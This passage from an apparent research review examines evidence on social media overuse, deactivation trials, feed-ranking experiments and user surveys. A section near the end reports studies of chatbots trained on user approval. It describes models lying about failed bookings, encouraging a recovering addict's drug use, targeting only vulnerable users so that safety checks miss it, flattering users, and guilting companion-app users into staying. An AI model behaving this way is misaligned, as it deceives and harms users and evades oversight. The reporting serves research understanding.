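Allcott and colleagues combine the two treatments to estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use. A reward of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, so if the effect is linear, each dollar per hour cuts it by about 22 minutes. The limits cut use by 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks, as much as a charge of $1.09 an hour would have. In the model, that $1.09 measures temptation, the extra value the apps seem to have in the moment.

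Habit makes the effect of temptation larger. According to the estimates, an extra minute a day in one three-week period leads to about 0.34 extra minutes a day in the next and 0.10 in the one after that. The sum over all later periods is about 0.49. Those extra minutes strengthen the habit in turn, so the long-run effect of temptation is

24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

This is 31 percent of 153 minutes, but it is an extrapolation, since the fall that the researchers observed was only half as large. Their model also implies that the limits should have become more effective as the habit weakened, but the effect declined slightly over the twelve weeks. The observed 16 percent is therefore the safer figure. However, 31 percent could also be too low, because most of the alternative assumptions that Allcott and colleagues tried gave higher estimates, and the main calculation assumes that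 the limits removed all temptation, which they surely did not.

Participants also differed widely from the average. According to the 2026 brief, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of social media use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

### What people reject when they set a limit

About 89 percent of the people who could set limits set at least one that would have restricted their earlier use. More than three weeks after the last survey, 78 percent still had one. The researchers asked them to choose between keeping the feature for another three weeks and receiving various sums of money, and carried out the choices of a few randomly selected participants. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep it.

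Paying for a limit on one's own use is better evidence than a complaint, because a person who endorsed all her use would have no reason to want a limit, let alone pay for one. Savulescu and Foddy's doubts about expressed regret hardly apply here, since participants gave up money and then lived with the restriction for weeks. They also chose it beforehand, knowing the limit might annoy them later.

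However, the 89 percent figure probably overstates the demand for limits. In the surveys, the researchers asked people how long they would ideally spend on each app and encouraged them to set limits to match. Before the experiment, only 23 percent had said they were moderately or very interested in limits, and about 5 percent, whom the researchers excluded, already used an app to restrict their phone use. Some participants may have set limits to please the researchers, but that would not easily explain why so many kept them after the surveys ended.

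People rejected only part of their use, and not always consistently. Their limits would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day across all apps. Actual use of the six tracked apps fell by less than half as much, mainly because people kept extending their limits. About half of the time they saved on those apps went to other apps on the same phone. An extension may be a lapse, or the person may have a good reason for it, such as a friend who needs an answer. As with Alice's order of fast food, it is not obvious which of the person's decisions to respect.

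Allcott and colleagues are using the different waiting times to study how delays affect people's choices about using an app. If a temptation fades within a couple of minutes, a short delay should let people decide more as they would have in advance, while still letting them use the app when they need it. Apple's and Google's built-in limits mostly let people override them immediately.

These results don't show that the design of the apps is at fault. Participants also said that they exercised too little, saved too little for retirement and ate too much unhealthy food, and people can exercise too little without any product designed to stop them. The experiment is much better evidence about whether people reject some of their social media use than about what causes it.

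### Leaving a platform altogether

Other experiments have paid people to stop using a platform entirely and measured whether they felt better. In 2018, Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran much larger trials before the 2020 American presidential election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025). The table compares the effects of deactivation with those of the payment and the limits, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The comparison is rough because the studies asked different questions.

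| Change in use | People analyzed | Average improvement in well-being or mood |
|---|---|---|
| No Facebook for four weeks, 2018 | 1,637 | 0.09 standard deviations |
| Payment to cut use for three weeks, 2020 | 1,933 | 0.09 |
| Optional time limits, 2020 | 1,933 | 0.04 (could be chance) |
| No Facebook for five extra weeks, 2020 | 17,802 | 0.060 |
| No Instagram for five extra weeks, 2020 | 13,480 | 0.041 |

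These gains are small. Leaving Facebook in 2020 would have moved a person at the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions about mood, the effect was equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". By comparison, the average psychological treatment, such as mindfulness or cognitive behavioral therapy, improves well-being by about 0.27 standard deviations.

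The Instagram result was also not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had measured. When they divided the sample by age and sex, Instagram's effect was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111, while Facebook's was concentrated among people over 35. They had not planned these comparisons, so other researchers need to confirm the results.

People who quit Facebook know they have quit and may report feeling better because they think they should, which could explain some of the gains. The 2020 trials partly guarded against this by paying all participants to leave. Of these, 27 percent received $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest received $25 to stay away for only the first week. Both groups therefore saw themselves as part of a study about leaving. But no placebo exists for deleting an app, so those who stayed away longer could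 still have expected to feel better.

The volunteers were also unusual. Fewer than 1 percent of the people invited by Meta, which owns both platforms, completed the experiment, and all who did were willing to leave for $25 a week. People who love Instagram and people who could not bear to be without it would have refused, and these two groups might respond very differently to leaving. Meta researchers were among the co-authors, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

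Earlier trials found larger effects on average, but their results varied widely. Allcott and colleagues compare their results with seven randomized trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimates range from 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, to 0.47, and both extremes come from studies of about 150 people or fewer. The average, weighted toward the more precise studies, is 0.11. The 2020 estimates are probably more reliable because their samples are many times larger.

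Short trials can miss benefits and regrets that take time to appear, such as regret at losing touch with distant friends. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial with a longer follow-up. For a week, some participants gave up their smartphones and others used them for an hour less each day. Both groups improved, but four months later the benefits were stronger and more stable among those who had only cut down. Participants reported their own phone use, which people estimate badly. Still, the result suggests that many people want to use their phones less but would not be better off without them.

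### Blocking the internet on phones

In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025), participants installed an app that blocked the internet on their phones, but not their computers, for two weeks. The trial therefore tested constant internet access more than any one platform. In the first group to use the block, average screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161, then rose to 265 after the block ended.

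Symptoms of depression improved by 0.56 standard deviations. Castelo and colleagues note that this is larger than the average effect of antidepressants, but the comparison makes the block look more effective than it should. The 0.56 is the change from participants' own earlier scores, whereas drug trials typically compare patients with people taking a placebo, who often improve too. Participants also knew that the study was about smartphones.

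According to Texas McCombs' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*, only 57 percent of participants installed the phone internet blocker and only a quarter lasted the full two weeks. Ferdinand, in an article on the trial, adds that those who kept to the block for at least ten days already had better mental health and attention than the others before it started. People also need the internet on their phones for maps, tickets and work, so the high dropout rate may not be a sign of compulsion.

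Even in gentler studies, people find it hard to follow instructions to cut down. *Social media reduction and friendship outcomes in youth* (2026) reports that only some of the young people assigned to reduce their use did so. The researchers therefore compared those who cut down with those who did not, which can't establish cause because the two groups may have differed to begin with. In *Reducing social media use via contingency management* (2026), Olgun, Deshais and colleagues used rewards to get four college students to cut down. The students used social media less but showed no clear increase in the alternative activities they had chosen. Four people are too few to generalize from, but the result suggests that people who cut down don't automatically do more of what they care about.

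### Why heavy use and small gains can go together

People don't feel much better after leaving a social media platform, even though many users spend hours a day on social media and wish they spent less. One reason is that they replace it with something similar. In the 2020 trials, people who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on its app but only 9 fewer minutes on their phones overall. People who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it but used all of that time on other apps. Because the trials mostly compared Facebook or Instagram with alternatives such as YouTube, TikTok and web browsers, they can't show the effect of going without any feed. Similarly, removing some of South Australia's gambling machines couldn't show the effect of removing them all.

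The minutes that people give up are the ones they value least. In the payment experiment, participants gave up 39 percent of their use for $2.50 an hour, so that time can't have been worth much to them, but it needn't have been miserable either. To estimate the cost of overuse, Allcott and colleagues assume that the loss from the 24 minutes a day due to temptation ranges from almost nothing to $1.09 an hour. The average loss is half of $1.09 an hour, or about 22 cents a day.

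Even such a small loss adds up to around $20 billion a year across American users. But the 2026 brief also cites estimates that individual platforms provide Americans with benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. People can use a platform more than they want to and still be better off overall for having it.

Small average gains are therefore compatible with a real conflict between what people do and what they want. They are also rather weak evidence about values. A man who prefers reading a novel to using social media may be no happier after an evening of reading, but he may still be right to prefer it. In the payment experiment, the clearest improvements were better concentration and less distraction, while happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression barely changed. Being less distracted matters to someone who wants to finish a book, even if it makes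 him no happier.

### Wanting everyone to leave

Nearly all these trials are also limited because each participant leaves while her friends stay. The protocol for a new trial, *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health*, raises this objection to earlier research and proposes assigning whole groups of young people together. Four economists have already found that whether friends leave too makes a large difference, at least to what people say they would pay.

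In 2023, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024). They then asked how much the students would need if other participants at their university were also being asked to deactivate. Finally, they asked the students to choose whether everyone taking part, themselves included, would leave the platform. Students who wanted everyone off could give up money to show how strongly they wanted it.

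| Average for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| What users wanted in order to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| What they wanted if others were asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| What they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The first and third rows are consistent because they compare using the platform with different alternatives. A student with the average answers about TikTok would pay $24 for nobody on campus to have it, so she is $24 worse off than if nobody had it. If she alone left, she would need $55 to be as well off as she is now. Being the only one without TikTok would therefore leave her $79 worse off than if nobody had it. She stays because leaving alone would make her even worse off. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

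Economists who rely on revealed preference measure a product's benefit by the payment people would demand to give it up. The median user in the 2018 trial wanted about $100 to leave Facebook. If part of that payment compensates for being left out, the full amount overstates the benefit and can even hide a loss. This problem differs from the one in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where impulse makes people stay too long. A trapped student may have perfect self-control and use TikTok exactly as much as she planned.

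The dollar amounts warrant caution. Only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to take part after learning that the study involved deactivation. The final samples were small, at 371 and 235 users, and mostly female. The researchers promised to carry out a collective deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and they never reached that threshold. They were unlikely to, since on average only 7 percent of undergraduates at these universities belonged to the recruiting company's panel. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may have come close to deception.

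Participants in the Instagram study thought the collective deactivation had a 45 percent chance of happening, and those who thought it more likely were no less eager for it. Students may still have found it easy to express disapproval of Instagram when they thought they were unlikely to have to pay for the deactivation. When the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, however, users on average wanted a substantial payment to accept everyone losing them.

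Users were also asked a simpler question: whether they would prefer to live in a world without the platform. For TikTok, 33 percent said yes, compared with the 60 percent who would pay for everyone to take a four-week break from it. Some students may want a break that their friends share, without wanting TikTok gone for good. Among Instagram users, 57 percent preferred a world without Instagram.

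The trap can arise from friends' choices even if an app is easy to put down, so it is distinct from designed compulsion. But companies have a reason to make it worse, because they can raise demand by making life less pleasant for people who stay away. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhones, which single out people without an iPhone by showing messages from Android users in green bubbles. Slot machines depend much less on this kind of social pressure. Mollie, for example, was not playing video poker to keep up with her friends.

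In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave for using a platform they wished everyone would lose. Others mentioned entertainment, information and addiction. A student who stays for her friends and a student who can't stop scrolling might both pay $24 to have TikTok switched off, but a better time limit would help only the second.

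## Tests of feed-ranking algorithms and of chatbots trained on user reactions

Deleting TikTok removes much more than its recommendations, so to isolate their effect, researchers have to change which posts people see and leave everything else alone. Several teams have done this, some with a platform's help and some without. They have shown that ranking can make people use a platform more, and that it sometimes favors posts people say they don't want. There is also some evidence that ranking can change people's political opinions, but very little that it permanently changes what they care about.

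### How a feed chooses what to show

*How Platform Recommenders Work*, by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), draws on company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents to reconstruct how recommender systems usually work. A typical system has four stages.

1. Moderation: automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, and mark some others for a lower position later.
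2. Candidate generation: a quick, rough method cuts what may be millions of items to about 500 that this user might plausibly want. On some platforms these are mostly recent posts from accounts she follows.
3. Ranking: a slower and more accurate model predicts how she would react to each candidate, and the system turns the predictions into a score.
4. Re-ranking: the system adjusts the order to improve the mix. Instagram, for example, lowers the score of successive posts from the same author.

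Engagement matters most in the third stage. Brown prints a simplified scoring formula based on Thorburn and colleagues' account:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Pr means the predicted probability, and dwell time is how long the user would spend looking at the item. The weights are only illustrative. In the example that follows, the system compares two posts, and the three penalties are left out for now.

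| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a comment | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Probability of a share | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Expected dwell time | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Score | 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.10 + 2.00 = 2.36 | 0.05 + 0.45 + 0.50 + 2.40 = 3.40 |

The user is four times as likely to like post A as post B, but the formula ranks post B first because she is more likely to comment on it, share it and linger over it. The formula scores a furious comment the same as a delighted one, so post A might be a friend's wedding photograph and post B an insulting remark about people who vote as she does.

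Engagement-based ranking orders items by their predicted engagement. Thorburn and colleagues stress that no real platform optimizes for engagement alone. For example, if a filter gave post B a 15 percent chance of being clickbait, the post would lose 1.5 points and drop below post A. Some user reactions also have negative weights, such as choosing Instagram's option to see fewer posts like this one. Platforms also revise the weights, for instance when a bigger like button draws more likes and makes each one a weaker sign of what the user wants.

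In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Jonathan Stray makes a reasonable case that engagement-based ranking isn't always bad for users. Someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it, and people spend more of their time on things that matter to them.

Netflix is a good example of what Stray has in mind. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) analyzed an experiment on 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept the initial recommendation software, while the other received every improvement Netflix made during the experiment. The improvements increased viewing and moved it away from the biggest hits toward moderately popular titles. The most likely explanation is that people found more programs they wanted to watch.

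But Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, measured only use. They treat the extra viewing as a sign that the recommendations suited people better, an assumption that fails in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a user with two minds. The assumption is safer for films that people pick from a menu than for videos that play automatically.

### Asking users about each post

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues checked the assumption by showing 806 Twitter users what the algorithm had picked for them and asking whether they wanted it. At the time of the study, in February 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted about ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would stay on a tweet for two minutes.

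A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm chose for each user and covered the page so that she couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts she followed. She then saw all the tweets in random order and said how each one made her feel and whether she wanted to see more like it. Comparing the two sets separates the algorithm's influence from the user's choice of whom to follow.

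| Algorithm's tweets compared with the newest tweets | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

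Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, yet the political tweets it chose were ones people said they wanted less. This is the most direct evidence that what raises engagement can differ from what users say they want. The gap is fairly small, though, and across all tweets people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. These results therefore don't support critics' claim that the whole feed is forced on unwilling users.

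Milli and colleagues also built each participant a third timeline from the ten tweets that participant had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. People seem to endorse some of the hostility they see when it is aimed at the other side. A platform that ranked posts by stated preference might respect its users' wishes and still worry informed observers.

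The third timeline had only about twenty tweets to draw on, half of them picked by the algorithm, so a platform with millions of posts might do better. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit measured satisfaction with single tweets and feelings immediately after reading them, so it can't show whether anyone's attitudes had changed by the following week.

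### Switching the algorithm off

The largest test of lasting effects took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American presidential election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and left the others with the usual algorithm. Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2023) reports that the researchers followed about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users from October to December.

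People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms, which is good evidence that the ranking itself causes some of the use. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that they spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead, much as people who deactivated Instagram did.

Replacing engagement-based feeds with chronological ones changed their content a great deal, and not always for the better. On Facebook, the chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds.

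None of this detectably changed political attitudes over the three months. The researchers looked at how extreme people's views were, what they knew about politics, and affective polarization, which is hostility toward the opposing party. Iyer describes a related Facebook experiment that cut people's exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third and had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes. Another removed all reshared posts from people's feeds and also didn't change polarization.

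These null results are strong evidence against the idea that a feed's ranking has an ongoing influence on users' politics that would weaken if the platform turned the ranking off. They are weaker evidence that ranking never affected anyone. Three months is short compared with the years many participants had already spent with the algorithm. Participants' friends also kept the usual feed, so the algorithm still influenced what those friends saw and passed on. And views may be unusually hard to change in the last weeks of a presidential campaign.

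Meta's involvement is another reason for some caution. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor and the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching to a chronological feed changes everything at once, so its good and bad effects may cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one kind of post, without permission from X (formerly Twitter). *Science* published the work in 2025.

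The participants in the two experiments were 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who installed a browser extension in the summer of 2024. Each time a participant opened the feed, the extension sent the posts to a language model, which checked the political ones for eight signs of hostility, such as contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to compromise. A post with at least four signs counted as hostile. The extension left the feed unchanged for three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment and added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics in the other. A control group in each experiment kept the normal feed.

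The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that Americans' feelings toward the other party have taken about three years to cool by that much. Northeastern Global News quotes one of the researchers as saying that they removed nothing from the feeds. About three-quarters of participants reported noticing no effect on their experience of X, so it is unlikely that people were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

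This is strong evidence that the order of posts can change an attitude within a week. But the change was small, and either figure could plausibly be close to zero. The extension also affected anger and sadness while people were reading, by roughly 4 to 5 points out of 100, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey. Nobody checked whether the change in warmth lasted any longer.

The experiment also provides less evidence about designed compulsion than about hostile content. In the 2024 version of the paper, neither change had a significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reposts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If these results hold generally, X could show people less hostility without losing much engagement, and it would be hard to argue that the hostility is there to keep them scrolling.

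### Switching the algorithm on

Guess and colleagues tested what happens when people lose an algorithm they are used to. If the feed had already changed people's opinions, those opinions might persist without it, and the experiment would then find no effect. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), tested both removing the algorithm and introducing it. X lets people choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one feed or the other and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks.

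The table compares people who switched with similar people who kept the feed they had. All figures are differences in percentage points.

| At the end of the experiment | Switched the algorithm on | Switched it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
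| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant, but none in the right-hand column are. The right-hand results agree with the Meta experiment, and the middle ones suggest why it found no effect.

Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm leads people to new accounts, which they then choose to follow. Compared with the chronological feed, it showed people 58 percent fewer posts from news organizations and 27 percent more from political activists, and it favored conservative posts over liberal ones. People who had newly switched it on began to follow conservative activists, and switching it off doesn't unfollow those accounts. After seven weeks, their chronological feeds, which contain posts only from accounts they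 follow, would have had 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched it on.

Gauthier and colleagues' experiment comes closest of all the field tests to showing a preference shift. Its weak point is the claim that the effect lasts, because the researchers never switched the newly exposed users back to the chronological feed to see whether their opinions reverted. They infer persistence from a different group, long-term users of the algorithm whose opinions didn't change when they lost it. Users who started on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it, and they were older and better educated than that group. Adjusting for such differences didn't alter the result, but people who choose to avoid an algorithm may also react to one unusually strongly. Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, so the estimates are also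 imprecise.

It is even less clear that the change would count as corruption. The shift was mainly among Republicans and independents, and Democrats' views hardly moved. The results are consistent with a conservative's view that these users had finally heard arguments that news organizations play down, and with a liberal's view that activists had misled them. The experiment found no effect on well-being and no sign that the users regretted their new opinions.

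The experiment also does not show that pursuing engagement moved people to the right. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, so the algorithm clearly favored popular posts. But Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on a platform's owner, and an algorithm that amplified both sides equally might have had no overall effect.

### A campaign that taught the recommender

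In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to get its users to sleep. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, in which they told viewers that it was late and they should go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these clips higher for a randomly chosen tenth of its users until one had appeared in the person's feed.

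*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 users who were due to receive reminders with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, the first group spent 14.75 percent more time on the app late at night and 2.18 percent more time overall. Eight weeks after the campaign, their late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher.

Luo and colleagues believe that the recommender had been underestimating how much some users liked celebrity videos. It seldom showed them any, so it had little data to correct the estimate. The reminders happened to feature celebrities, and when people watched them, the recommender updated its estimates. Afterward, these users' feeds contained a larger share of videos about games, anime and sports, which fans of celebrity videos also tend to watch, and a smaller share about books, cars and current affairs. Time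 spent on live broadcasts, which the ranking change didn't cover, stayed the same, so it is less likely that the celebrities had simply made people like the app more.

The explanation is plausible, but it has to account for a large effect. Only 18 percent of the users due to receive a reminder got one, compared with 2 percent of the others. If the clip caused the whole difference, a single short video nearly doubled late-night use among the people who saw it because of the campaign. Yet their feeds barely changed. The share of games, which grew the most, rose from 3.9 to about 4.1 percent, or less than one extra video in the 400 that a typical user receives each day. People also became more likely to watch whatever the feed offered. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better video selection within each category, but they can't rule out a change in the users themselves.

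Luo and colleagues measured use and the content of feeds, and they describe the effect on users' welfare as an open question. They say the feed came to match users' preferences better, but a woman who had meant to be asleep by midnight might disagree. If they are right, the software learned from her reaction to a request to stop how to keep her watching, without anybody intending it, much as Wei Dai feared. A platform can't judge a well-meant feature by its first week, because the recommender keeps learning from users' reactions to it.

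### The evidence for preference shift

A recommender can seem to change people's tastes when it is only showing them content that matches the tastes they already have. Moehring used comments on Reddit to estimate what would happen if the site ranked news separately for each user to maximize engagement. People who usually engaged with credible publishers would continue to do so, while people who engaged with less credible publishers would see an even larger share of news from them. The second group would seem to be becoming more gullible, although nobody's tastes change in the calculation. Milli and colleagues make a similar point about extreme channels on YouTube, which viewers often reach through subscriptions and links from other sites.

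Randomized experiments avoid this problem, and they provide moderate evidence of shifts in political opinions and weak evidence of shifts in anything deeper. Gauthier and colleagues found that views on current events changed within weeks, but party loyalty, which belongs to the identity layer of Kanwal and Tran's four layers of preference, did not. Hostility toward the other party changed by two degrees on a 100-degree scale in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, but did not change in the other two. None of the experiments tracked a change in taste or values for months after the feed returned to normal, and none measured whether people approved of having changed.

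There is no field evidence of a system converting people to increase their later engagement, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. A platform could test for this by comparing systems that plan over longer and shorter periods, but outside researchers can't.

The experiments could also be missing a large effect, because they change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stay the same. If politicians and journalists learn to write what the algorithm rewards, people with chronological feeds will read those posts too, and a comparison between the two groups will show no difference.

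### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot trained on users' reactions has many more ways to please them than a feed does, because it writes a new reply for each person instead of choosing from existing posts. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models to earn good ratings from simulated users. Some models learned to say that a booking had gone through when it had failed, or to encourage a recovering addict to take drugs. When only 2 percent of the simulated users were open to such manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else, so an ordinary safety check could easily miss the problem. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what such training can produce but not how real people would respond.

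In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with their doubts and angry impulses. The company began withdrawing the update within days. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Early tests had suggested that users liked the new version. The public complaints and the withdrawal make this one of the clearer cases in which critics and a company agreed that a system had followed users' reactions too closely, but nobody measured whether the update had changed anyone's values.

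In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became surer they were in the right and less willing to make amends than people who talked to a less flattering one. They also rated the flattering replies as better and were more willing to use that chatbot again. A company that trained a chatbot on those ratings would make it more flattering, and its users would not object. The effect on people's judgment is closer to value corruption than longer use is, but the researchers measured it right after the conversation, so the study does not show whether it lasts.

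Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, sometimes answer a user's goodbye with messages that discourage leaving. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps and found that about two in five drew replies that used guilt, neediness or a hint of something the user would miss. In experiments, such replies increased users' activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. Users stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The researchers couldn't tell whether companies had written this behavior into the apps or the chatbots had picked it up in training. One of the six apps never did it, so the behavior is evidently avoidable.

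## Surveys of users and the public

The experiments on ranking and on chatbots provide little evidence about whether people approve of how they use these products. Pollsters have asked thousands of people versions of that question. Some of them rarely or never use the products, and their views matter in judging whether nearly everyone agrees. About half of American adults say they spend too much time on their phones, and most people in one Australian survey rated gambling machines very harmful. People agree much less about individual platforms, or about what adults should be free to do.

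### Too much time

In May and June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organization, asked 9,750 adults whether they spent too much, too little or about the right amount of time on their smartphones. In the autumn of 2025, Pew had asked 1,458 American teenagers a similar question about each platform they used (Faverio, Park and Gottfried, 2026, *Teens’ Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat*).

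| Who answered, and about what | Too much | About right | Too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults, smartphone | 53% | 36% | 3% |
| Adults aged 18 to 29, smartphone | 70% | 20% | 2% |
| Adults aged 65 and over, smartphone | 25% | 54% | 3% |
| Teenagers, TikTok | 28% | 63% | 9% |
| Teenagers, Instagram | 19% | 71% | 10% |
| Teenagers, Snapchat | 19% | 67% | 14% |

Most teenage users of each platform had no complaint about the time they spent there. They seem far more contented than people a few years older, but the two groups answered different questions. A teenager might think 45 minutes is reasonable on each of four apps and still think three hours on her phone is too much.

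Bishop, Sidoti and Anderson (2026), in *About half of Americans say they spend too much time*, also report that 45 percent of adults had tried to cut back on their phone use in the past year. A quarter of those said they had been very or extremely successful, about half said somewhat successful, and the rest reported little or no success. That last group makes up about 11 percent of all adults. They come closest to being cases of designed compulsion, since they wanted to use their phones less and found they couldn't. But Pew didn't ask what had kept them on their phones, which could have been a video feed, a group chat or an employer who sends messages at night.

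People also see large benefits. In the same survey, 73 percent said their phone helped them stay informed and 3 percent said it hurt. For feeling connected to others, the figures were 51 and 12 percent. Sleep was the clearest harm, with 41 percent saying their phone hurt it and 5 percent saying it helped. People can also want less screen time without thinking it is bad for them. A YouGov poll found that 53 percent of Americans wanted to spend less time looking at screens and 34 percent did not, but more thought screen time was good for their lives (37 percent) than bad (23 percent).

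About seven in ten teenage users called their experience of each platform mostly positive, and only 3 percent called it mostly negative. Faverio and colleagues report that 28 percent of teenage TikTok users said they spent too much time on it, while 44 percent of parents said this of their own teenager. Parents may notice a problem that the teenager can't see, or they may just have a lower opinion of TikTok.

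### Which sessions people regret

General questions about phone use don't show which parts of it people reject, so some researchers question people after each session. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 people aged 18 to 33, most of them students, for a week. After closing a social media app, participants rated their regret from 1 to 7 and said whether they had stayed for a shorter or longer time than intended.

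Across 1,445 sessions, regret had a correlation of 0.48 with staying longer than intended, but only 0.20 with session length. In a statistical model that included both, session length added very little. Regret was also higher late at night, even after accounting for the longer sessions at that time. People apparently object more to breaking a plan or losing sleep than to spending a long time on an app. Such regret fits the idea of a product overriding its user's values much better than screen time does.

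This result has three limitations. Participants gave both ratings in the same short survey, so someone annoyed with herself could easily have rated both higher. The average answer about intended time was 4.19 on a scale with a midpoint of 4, so the typical session ran only slightly longer than intended, if at all. The researchers had also recruited people who used social media for at least an hour or two a day.

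For *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected a screenshot every five seconds from the phones of 17 Android users and had a language model sort 34,313 images of social media use by activity. Each evening, participants reviewed their own screenshots and marked the sessions they regretted. They were most likely to regret viewing posts that an algorithm had recommended and reading comments. When they opened an app to message somebody, they ended up doing something else more than 60 percent of the time, and they regretted getting sidetracked slightly more than doing what they had intended.

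The platform chooses the recommended posts in a feed, so this is some evidence against the ranking. But people may turn to recommended posts mostly when they are bored or avoiding something. Some of Ahmed and colleagues' participants said they opened social media to put off an unwanted task, and they might have regretted any distraction from it.

### Wishing a platform away

In 2024 the Harris Poll asked Americans aged 18 to 27 whether they wished each of several products "was never invented". Half said so of X and 47 percent of TikTok, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2024). The figure for Instagram was 34 percent. Fortune reports lower figures for smartphones (21 percent), messaging apps (19 percent) and YouTube (15 percent). In the same poll, 52 percent said social media had benefited their lives and 29 percent said it had hurt them.

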